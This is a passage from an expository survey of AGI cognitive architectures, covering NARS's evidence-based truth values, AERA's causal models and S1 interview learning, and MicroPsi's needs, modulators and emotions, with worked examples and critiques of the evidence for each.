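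Wang admires the rival definition's exactness and simplicity and does not call it wrong, but he also wants a definition to stay close to ordinary usage and to guide research, and he thinks the rival does less well at both. His own proposal drew a set of commentaries in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined intelligence rather than AI. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that success at tasks should count for somewhat more, as it does when people judge animals or human experts. Thórisson was more sympathetic and offered a longer formula in the title of his commentary, *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020). Xu (2024), another researcher at Temple University, keeps the core of Wang's idea in *What is Meant by AGI?*. He defines general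 intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources, according to certain principles, and leaves room for disagreement about what they are.

### How NARS weighs evidence

NARS is Wang's attempt to turn the definition into a working system. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) describes it as a reasoning system with two parts, a logic and a control mechanism. The logic's basic statement links two terms, as in "robin is a kind of bird". The system is called "non-axiomatic" because no statement is an axiom, so new evidence can revise any belief.

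Each belief carries two numbers, a frequency $f$ and a confidence $c$. If $w$ is the total amount of evidence and $w^+$ the positive part, then

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

where $k$ is a positive constant, here 1. Suppose NARS has compared robins with four typical properties of birds and found three of them. The frequency is 3/4 = 0.75 and the confidence 4/5 = 0.8. If a fifth property also matches, the frequency rises to 4/5 = 0.8 and the confidence to 5/6, or about 0.83.

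The confidence depends on how far the next case could move the frequency. After three matches out of four, the fifth case could bring the frequency down to 0.6 or up to 0.8. The confidence is 1 minus the width of that range, or 0.8. With 300 matches out of 400, the frequency would still be 0.75, but the confidence would be 0.998, because a single case could hardly change the frequency.

In a deduction, the frequency of the conclusion is the product of the two premises' frequencies, and its confidence is the product of both frequencies and both confidences. Suppose NARS believes that robins are birds ($f = 1$, $c = 0.9$) and that birds fly ($f = 0.9$, $c = 0.9$). It concludes that robins fly, with a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.73$. Confidence falls as the chain of deductions gets longer.

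Induction draws a general statement from examples. Suppose the premises are that robins fly and that robins are birds, both with $f = 1$ and $c = 0.9$. These support the conclusion that birds fly, but robins are only one kind of bird and supply at most one piece of evidence. The confidence could not exceed $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ even if the premises were certain. The premises' confidences reduce the evidence to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so the confidence is $0.81/1.81$, or about 0.45. If sparrows then provide the same amount of independent evidence, NARS adds the two amounts and the confidence rises to $1.62/2.62$, or about 0.62.

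Wang insists that these numbers are not probabilities. A probability is a single number, so it does not record how much evidence lies behind it. The axioms of probability also require a system's beliefs to be consistent with one another, which no system can ensure if it lacks the time to compare them all. The consistency argument is the stronger one, because a statistician can also record the amount of evidence by using a distribution over possible frequencies instead of one number.

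### What NARS thinks about next

A task for NARS can be a piece of knowledge to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. The system groups its tasks and beliefs into concepts, so the concept "bird" holds everything that mentions birds. At each step it selects a concept, a task and a belief according to their priorities, and applies an inference rule to the task and belief. The priorities keep changing to reflect the system's past experience and the current context.

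Suppose someone asks NARS whether robins fly. If the belief that birds fly has a high priority, NARS soon finds the deduction above and can answer at once. It may then spend more time looking for a better answer, or turn to something more urgent. When its memory is full, it drops items with low priority, so it can lose a well-supported belief that it has not used for a long time, even if the belief would have been useful later.

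If asked the same question again, NARS may take a different path and give a different answer. Wang therefore says that NARS has no algorithm for solving a type of problem, although each individual step follows an algorithm. Learning, planning and remembering are aspects of this one process and have no separate modules. Much therefore depends on the priorities, and in January 2025 Wang still listed the control mechanism as a focus of development.

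### Judging NARS

Good evidence for NARS is hard to define. Wang rejects fixed sets of problems as a measure of machine intelligence, because engineers can prepare a system for them. NARS has few innate skills, and its abilities depend mostly on its experience. Wang recommends using NARS only where no efficient special-purpose method is available.

Wang points out that NARS reproduces several human biases and fallacies. He thinks many of these are reasonable ways of coping with scarce knowledge and time, and look like errors only because psychologists judge them by classical logic or probability theory.

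Peter Wason's selection task shows how this argument might work. People see four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. In classical logic the right choice is the A and the 7, since only those cards could break the rule, but many people choose the A and the 4. In a logic that counts positive evidence, turning over the 4 can be useful, because a vowel on the back would support the rule. But the 7 is still informative in such a logic, so this does not fully explain why people leave it out. Human-like mistakes are also only indirect evidence that a system could do what people do.

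Wang's 2019 paper also contrasts NARS with deep learning, the training of large neural networks. He argues that deep learning has trouble when data arrive piece by piece in real time, and that it produces a single mapping from inputs to outputs, whereas NARS keeps reorganising all its knowledge. The criticism still fits most language models, since their weights normally stay fixed during use. But such a model can adapt a good deal within a single task. When GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, it adapted to new environments with little initial knowledge, though this did not change its weights.

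### AERA and the constructivist method

Thórisson's group shares Wang's assumption, and *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) starts from his definition of intelligence. Unlike Wang, the group wants to build controllers for machinery such as robots, cars and power grids, and it has no interest in imitating the human mind.

Their method goes back to Thórisson's 2009 paper *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* Engineers usually design each mental function as a separate module and connect the modules by hand. Thórisson's group argues that this cannot produce a general intelligence, because a system for complex and partly unknown environments would need more knowledge and structure than people can write. A constructivist designer instead supplies a small seed and the principles by which the system builds the rest.

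The success of language models supports half of this argument. Nobody wrote their knowledge by hand, and they are far more general than any system engineers assembled from modules. But their designers fixed the structure of the network in advance and let training set its weights. A choice between hand-built and self-built systems omits this option. Thórisson's group would still want the system to keep rebuilding itself after deployment.

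AERA's seed contains some top-level goals, called drives, and a few initial models. A model is a small piece of code that links a cause to an effect. If AERA observes the cause, it predicts the effect. If the effect is a goal, AERA adopts the cause as a sub-goal. For example, a model might set an object's new position equal to its old position plus its speed multiplied by the time. If a hand is at 10 centimetres and moves at 5 centimetres a second, AERA predicts that it will be at 20 centimetres after two seconds. If the goal is for the hand to be there by then, AERA runs the same model backwards, calculates $(20-10)/2 = 5$, and sets that speed as a sub-goal. Many models run in both directions at once, so AERA keeps predicting while it plans.

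AERA learns when a prediction fails or when a goal succeeds without any model having predicted it. It takes the relevant earlier events, sets aside those its existing models have already used, and builds candidate models from the rest, assuming that earlier events cause later ones. Nivel and colleagues admit that this is closer to guessing than to proving. A candidate model might link a cock's crow to the sunrise, and its predictions would usually be right, but it would fail if AERA tried to bring about a sunrise by making the cock crow.

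A new model starts with a low reliability, which rises or falls with its success. AERA switches a model off if its reliability falls below one threshold and deletes it below another. It can also delete models it has not used recently. Like NARS, AERA always has more possible inferences than it has time for, so it schedules them by urgency and expected value and drops the least promising when resources run short.

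Nivel and colleagues considered NARS the closest relative of their system, AERA. NARS had a richer set of inferences, including analogy, and better abstraction. But AERA treated time as a basic part of every fact, which matters for a machine that has to act at the right moment. NARS introduced time only at the seventh of its nine levels of logic, and its existing implementation reached only the sixth.

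### Learning to conduct an interview

The main test of AERA was a system called S1, which learned to hold a conversation by watching two people talk. The people saw each other as animated figures on a screen, with a table of objects between them. S1 received their movements, words and intonation. After watching for long enough, it took over the role of either person.

In the first experiment, one person asked the other to move coloured cubes and spheres. The seed contained four commands (move hand, grab, release and point at), categories for objects, colours, roles and speech, and models of what the commands do. S1 watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns of conversation. It learned, for example, that one way to move an object is to grab it and then move the hand, and that "there" goes with a pointing gesture.

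The second experiment was an interview about recycling with a 100-word vocabulary, and S1 received no grammar. S1's seed also contained models that rewarded the interviewer for getting the other person to speak, and the interviewee for speaking. S1 needed about 20 hours of observation and 8,000 turns, 480 times as long as before, mainly because the sentences were much more varied.

Nivel and colleagues found no errors in S1's behaviour in either experiment. S1 built correct sentences, gave suitable answers and pointed at the right objects at the right time. It had seen an interviewer interrupt when time was running out near the end of an interview. In a new situation, where a person deliberately gave long answers to the first questions, S1 predicted that it would miss the deadline and interrupted.

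This was an impressive result for 2013, especially given how little S1 started with. But the people in the experiments were two of S1's developers, who kept to an agreed range of behaviour, and in the interview S1 talked with one of the people it had watched. Nivel and colleagues expected, but had not shown, that the skills would carry over to other people. They also looked for errors by inspecting videos that ran to tens of minutes. Half an hour at the pace of the observed interviews would contain about 200 turns, and a system that makes mistakes in 1.5% of its turns would have about a 5% chance of making none in 200.

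S1 learned only from surprises, so it had difficulty with hidden causes and with relations such as similarity. It had no curiosity and could not design experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. AERA can record its own operation and build models of it, but S1 did not use this ability. The experiments therefore showed that S1 could improve its models of a conversation, but did not test whether it could improve the way it thinks.

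The project continued after its European funding ended in 2012, and Cisco Systems has supported it since 2019. The newest entries in AERA's *Publications* date from 2023 and include work on causal reasoning with uncertain information and on systems that generate their own explanations.

### Gradual change in place of proof

Schmidhuber and Steunebrink, who had tried to implement the Gödel machine, helped write *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper argues that a Gödel machine needs either very powerful axioms or a search that probably takes too much computation, and that the proofs it requires are extremely hard.

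AERA avoids the proof by making only small changes. It may always add a model, because a new model has little influence until it has proved reliable, and it may always remove one, because that model has already performed badly and better candidates can replace it. The best available models survive, but they may not be the best possible. The designers also prevent AERA from rewriting some parts of itself, including the management of its motivations, so that it cannot remove the constraints they have set. Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber returned to this gradual approach at the 2016 AGI conference in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*.

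AERA's developers still describe it as the only system that can achieve bounded recursive self-improvement. That claim is hard to defend now that the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors edit their own code and measure the results, although they do this in separate rounds of testing, while AERA changes as it operates. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current systems need fresh data, computing power or contact with an environment to keep their improvement open-ended. AERA has such contact by design, since it tests every prediction against the world.

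Such tests are only as reliable as the experience they draw on. Nivel and colleagues concede that AERA's changes would be useless in an environment that gave it misleading or insufficient information. Even with accurate information, a model that works 999 times out of 1,000 will look reliable, and if the one exception destroys the machine, AERA will have no chance to delete the model.

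## MicroPsi, which starts from human motivation

Joscha Bach's MicroPsi puts drives at the centre of the design, whereas AERA's designers fix a few drives in advance and leave most of the rest to learning. In *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, Bach (2016) favours the view that a mind has to satisfy many particular constraints rather than follow one organising principle. In this view, human minds solve a very specific class of control problems, such as keeping a body fed and maintaining a place in a group, and general intelligence is a by-product.

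### From Psi theory to MicroPsi

Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, published the Psi theory in 1999 in a book whose German title means "blueprint for a soul". The theory describes how thinking, needs and emotions together control what people do in complex, changing situations. Dörner's group turned parts of it into a computer program. Bach (2005) points out in *Studying Emotion and Interaction between Autonomous Cognitive Agents* that older cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R were mostly used to model symbolic reasoning and to study each process in isolation.

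Dörner wrote for psychologists, and according to Bach's MicroPsi Project website, the theory had little influence on computer science. Bach published the first papers on MicroPsi in 2003. He restated the theory more formally, added ideas about memory, categories and attention, and supplied a toolkit for building agents.

*Seven Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (Bach, 2008), presented at the first AGI conference, drew general lessons for the field. Bach argued that researchers should build whole architectures, choose methods to suit the problem, and aim for the big picture instead of narrow solutions. They should connect a system's symbols to its perceptions without getting stuck in the philosophical debate about how symbols acquire meaning, and they should not wait for robot bodies. The system should also be autonomous. Finally, he warned that intelligence will not emerge by itself.

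The fullest account of the design is Bach's 2009 book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, which shares its main title with his 2007 doctoral thesis. By then the software had grown to about 60,000 lines of Java and was hard to maintain. *MicroPsi 2* (Bach, 2012) describes a complete rewrite in Python, begun in 2011.

### How needs compete for control

MicroPsi agents have bodily, social and cognitive needs. Bodily needs include food, water and an undamaged body. Social needs include affiliation (acceptance by others) and legitimacy (living up to norms the agent has made its own). The cognitive needs are competence, certainty and aesthetics. Aesthetics rewards the agent for finding better ways to represent things. Every goal the agent adopts must serve at least one need.

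Each need resembles a leaking tank. Its level $v$ runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and most levels fall over time until the agent does something to refill them. The gap between the current level and a full tank produces an urge. In a later version of the model, the strength of the urge is

$$u = w\,(1-v)^2$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much this need counts compared with the others. Because of the square, a small shortage hardly registers and a large one dominates. The model calculates urgency separately, from the time left to act, since even a weak need may have only a short window in which the agent can satisfy it.

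The cognitive needs work in the same way. When an expected event fails to happen, certainty falls and the agent becomes more likely to explore. Success raises competence and failure lowers it, so learning a skill can become a goal in itself. *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (Bach, 2012) distinguishes skill at a particular task from general competence, which the agent uses as a rough guide to how much risk to take.

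To choose a motive, the agent considers the strength of each urge, the opportunities at hand and the chance of success. Suppose a robot needs water and fuel, both with a weight of 1. Its water level is 0.3 and its fuel level 0.4, so the urges are 0.49 and 0.36. It has a 60% chance of getting water from the only spring it knows, which is far away, and a 90% chance of getting fuel nearby. If it multiplies each urge by the chance of success, the scores are about 0.29 for water and 0.32 for fuel, so it goes for the fuel even though thirst is the stronger urge.

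On the way, water drops to 0.2 and fuel to 0.35. Both scores are now about 0.38, with water slightly ahead. A robot that always followed the highest score would turn round, and might turn back a moment later. MicroPsi prevents this with a selection threshold, a bonus for the motive already in control. If the bonus is 0.1, water needs a score above 0.48 to take over. If water fell to 0.05, its score would be 0.54, and the robot would abandon the fuel. Otherwise the robot reaches the fuel and refuels to 0.9. The fuel score then falls to 0.01, or 0.11 with the bonus, and the robot sets off for the spring.

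Refilling a tank also produces a pleasure signal, which strengthens the link between the need and the situation that satisfied it. The signal passes back through the agent's record of recent events, so the steps that led to the spring become a plan for the next time the agent is thirsty.

### Anxiety without an anxiety module

Needs determine what the agent pursues, and a handful of settings called modulators determine how it thinks while pursuing it. Arousal is general readiness for action. The resolution level sets how much detail goes into perception and planning, so a low level gives faster but rougher results. A higher selection threshold makes the agent more single-minded and less easily distracted. The securing rate sets how often the agent checks its surroundings.

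Bach treats an emotion as a configuration of these settings, usually directed at some object or situation. Anxiety combines uncertainty and low competence with high arousal and frequent checks of the surroundings, and the program has no separate component for it. If the robot finds its spring dry, its certainty and competence fall while its thirst keeps growing. Its arousal rises, and it looks around more often.

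Other emotions have different settings. Anger arises when something, usually another agent, blocks an important goal. Arousal and the selection threshold are high and resolution is low, so the agent acts quickly, with little thought, and directs its effort at the obstacle. Sadness arises when every known way to the goal is blocked and no one is to blame. Arousal is low, and a greater need for affiliation leads the agent to look for support. Bach models personality by changing the needs themselves. For example, an extravert gets a large reward from company but soon needs more.

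Many computer models of emotion instead list which events trigger which emotion. Bach's approach explains more, because the same settings that define anxiety also change the agent's behaviour. But a later version describes 32 emotions along about 20 dimensions, including status, sympathy and disgust. With that many dimensions, it could probably fit almost any list of emotions, so a good fit would be weak evidence that human emotions work this way.

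### Node nets and request confirmation networks

MicroPsi stores plans, concepts and perceptions in a single network, the node net. Each node adds up the activation it receives, applies a function to the total and passes the result along weighted links. With suitable functions, the nodes behave like an ordinary neural network. They can also represent symbols, because the links have types. The four basic ones come from Dörner's theory:

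| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| por | leads to | "walk to the spring" to "drink" |
| ret | comes from | "drink" to "walk to the spring" |
| sub | has as a part | "spring" to "moving water" |
| sur | is part of | "moving water" to "spring" |

From any concept, the sub links lead down eventually to sensors and to actions such as moving the eyes. This connects the symbol "spring" to the world. Other types of link attach names to concepts and sort the concepts into classes.

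Perception works both bottom-up and top-down. Features picked up by the sensors activate hypotheses about what the object might be, and the agent then tests each hypothesis by looking for the other features it predicts. If only one hypothesis passes, the agent has recognised the object. If several pass, it explores further, and if none pass, it treats the object as new.

In earlier versions a central program supervised these tests. Bach and Herger (2015), in *Request confirmation networks for neuro-symbolic script execution*, replaced it with units that exchange signals only with their neighbours. To test whether something is a spring, the agent sends a request to the top node of that hypothesis, which passes the request down to its parts. When the parts must come in a fixed order, each unit blocks the next until its own test succeeds, and only the last can send confirmation back up. Alternatives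 are tested at the same time, and one success is enough. Units send their parent a "wait" signal while they are working, and the parent fails if these signals stop before any confirmation arrives. Bach and Herger show that ten simple artificial neurons can implement one such unit, so a neural network could in principle carry out a step-by-step procedure without a supervisor.

### What the tests measured

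The best quantitative evidence comes from Dörner's Psi program, not from MicroPsi. *Should successful agents have Emotions?* (Dörner and Starker, 2004) reports an experiment with a computer game in which a steam-driven robot has to survive on an island. The robot needs water, burns hazelnuts or sunflower seeds as fuel, and collects nuggets. Twenty people each controlled it for two hours, and 20 copies of Psi with different "personalities" played for an equivalent time. The researchers compared people and programs on eight measures, including successful moves, places visited, breakdowns and nuggets found, and obtained a canonical correlation of 0.88 between the two groups.

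That is a close match, but a canonical correlation weights the measures to make the match as close as possible, and it can be high in small samples. Dörner and Starker do not explain how they chose the personalities. If they adjusted them to fit the human players, the result is less impressive. Similar totals could also come from different ways of thinking. Dörner's group had already compared Psi with people in another game, as described in Storck and Dörner (1998), *Comparing the behaviour of PSI with human behaviour in the BioLab game*.

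Dörner and Starker then fixed arousal and resolution at a medium level in the same 20 programs and ran them again. The programs with working modulators broke down much less often and collected far more nuggets. They also visited fewer places, so their success did not come from exploring more. Katrin Hille had earlier studied a forerunner of the program and also found that "emotional" systems generally did better.

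This is good evidence that adjustable settings helped Psi on the island, but it doesn't show that the settings have to resemble human emotions. Psi was compared with a program designed to use modulators and then deprived of them. A program designed from the start to work without them might have done as well.

Bach's group used the first MicroPsi to build agents that explored simulated worlds, to run evolutionary simulations and to control robots. In 2012 he described its successor as still fragmentary, with only one simple world for experiments. The main demonstration of the request confirmation networks was in the game Minecraft, where an agent moved between fixed locations and examined each view through a window of 16 by 16 sensors. After forming a hypothesis for every location, it stopped forming new ones and recognised all the locations.

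Bach and Herger do not say how many locations they used, and they do not compare their method with another. The agent returned to the places where it had learned, and they left recognising a scene from a different angle to future work. They acknowledge that their networks are a way of representing knowledge, not a new way of learning it, which limits what such a test can measure. Neural networks of the time could already recognise far more varied images.

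For a later version of the motivation model, the developers marked events such as success or rejection in videos of actors, and the program displayed the resulting urges and emotions in real time. They concluded that the model could mimic plausible human behaviour, but did not claim that it was psychologically correct. People had interpreted each event for the program, and interpreting events is a large part of the problem.

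Others have used the theory without the whole architecture. *OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2013) formalised part of it as a model of emotion for video games, and OpenCog adopted the motivational system under the same name. A thesis from Utrecht University, *Towards motivated agents*, put MicroPsi's model of motivation into a Minecraft agent.

### Several needs or a single reward

AIXI and most of reinforcement learning use a single reward signal. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number. On this view, MicroPsi's needs are only a complicated way of calculating that number.

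The thirsty robot's two urges initially add up to $0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85$. If the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this sum, drinking enough to raise the water level from 0.3 to 0.8 earns 0.45, because the sum falls to 0.40. Raising the fuel level by the same amount, from 0.4 to 0.9, earns 0.35, so the single reward is higher for filling the emptier tank. MicroPsi calculates a similar summary, called valence, by subtracting total pain from total pleasure.

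Bach's side can reply that the sum discards useful information, because a reward of 0.45 does not show which need the agent satisfied. MicroPsi links the spring directly to thirst, so one visit can teach the robot where to go when it is next thirsty. An agent that receives only the total may need many visits to learn that the spring brings little reward when the water tank is full. Güss and Dörner (2017), in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition*, go further and see the interaction of motivation, emotion and thought as the real strength of human intelligence.

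But engineers could include the level of each tank in a reward-maximising agent's observations. The agent would then have this information even though its reward is one number. The remaining question, for the tanks and the modulators alike, is the practical one of how quickly a limited agent learns. Unlike AIXI, a real robot has reason to think less carefully when time is short, but it might learn when to do so from a single reward signal. Dörner and Starker's island experiment did not include an agent that received the summed reward and could adjust its own settings, though adding one would be a reasonable way to test this.

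A single reward is harder to fit to someone who refuses to trade one need for another, for example if no amount of food could make up for breaking a promise. In a weighted sum, enough satisfaction of one need can always make up for neglecting another. MicroPsi has the same difficulty, because its needs compete by strength and a large enough urge can outweigh any other.

*A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents* (Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich, 2014) objects that MicroPsi's needs are all hard-wired. Bach fixes the needs deliberately, to keep behaviour suitable while the goals that serve them change freely. But the designer still has to choose the needs and their weights, which is much the same problem as choosing a reward.

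### Bach on consciousness and language models

MicroPsi's agents have emotional states in Bach's functional sense, but no model of themselves that would give them access to their own feelings. Bach's later work comes closer to addressing this. He was lecturing on the step from computation to consciousness by 2014, and by 2025 he was leading the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, a research organisation that studies whether computers could be conscious. He suspects that consciousness helps a mind organise itself and learn, rather than appearing only once the mind is highly developed. He also thinks a person's conscious self is a kind of simulation run by the brain, so he sees no reason in principle why a computer could not run one.

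Bach takes language models seriously but thinks they acquire their abilities very differently from living minds. Training imposes structure on a network from outside, using far more text than anyone could read, while an organism organises itself from within. As deep learning advanced, he moved away from the idea that researchers must build each mental function by hand. If most of cognition is learned, researchers need to understand what directs the learning, which Bach still thinks is a system of needs. The latest extension of MicroPsi's motivation model was for conversational agents.

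Language models have become very capable without hunger, loneliness or any similar built-in need. This counts against the idea that solving hard problems requires human-like motivation. Bach's case is stronger for an agent that has to decide for itself, over months or years, which problems are worth solving.
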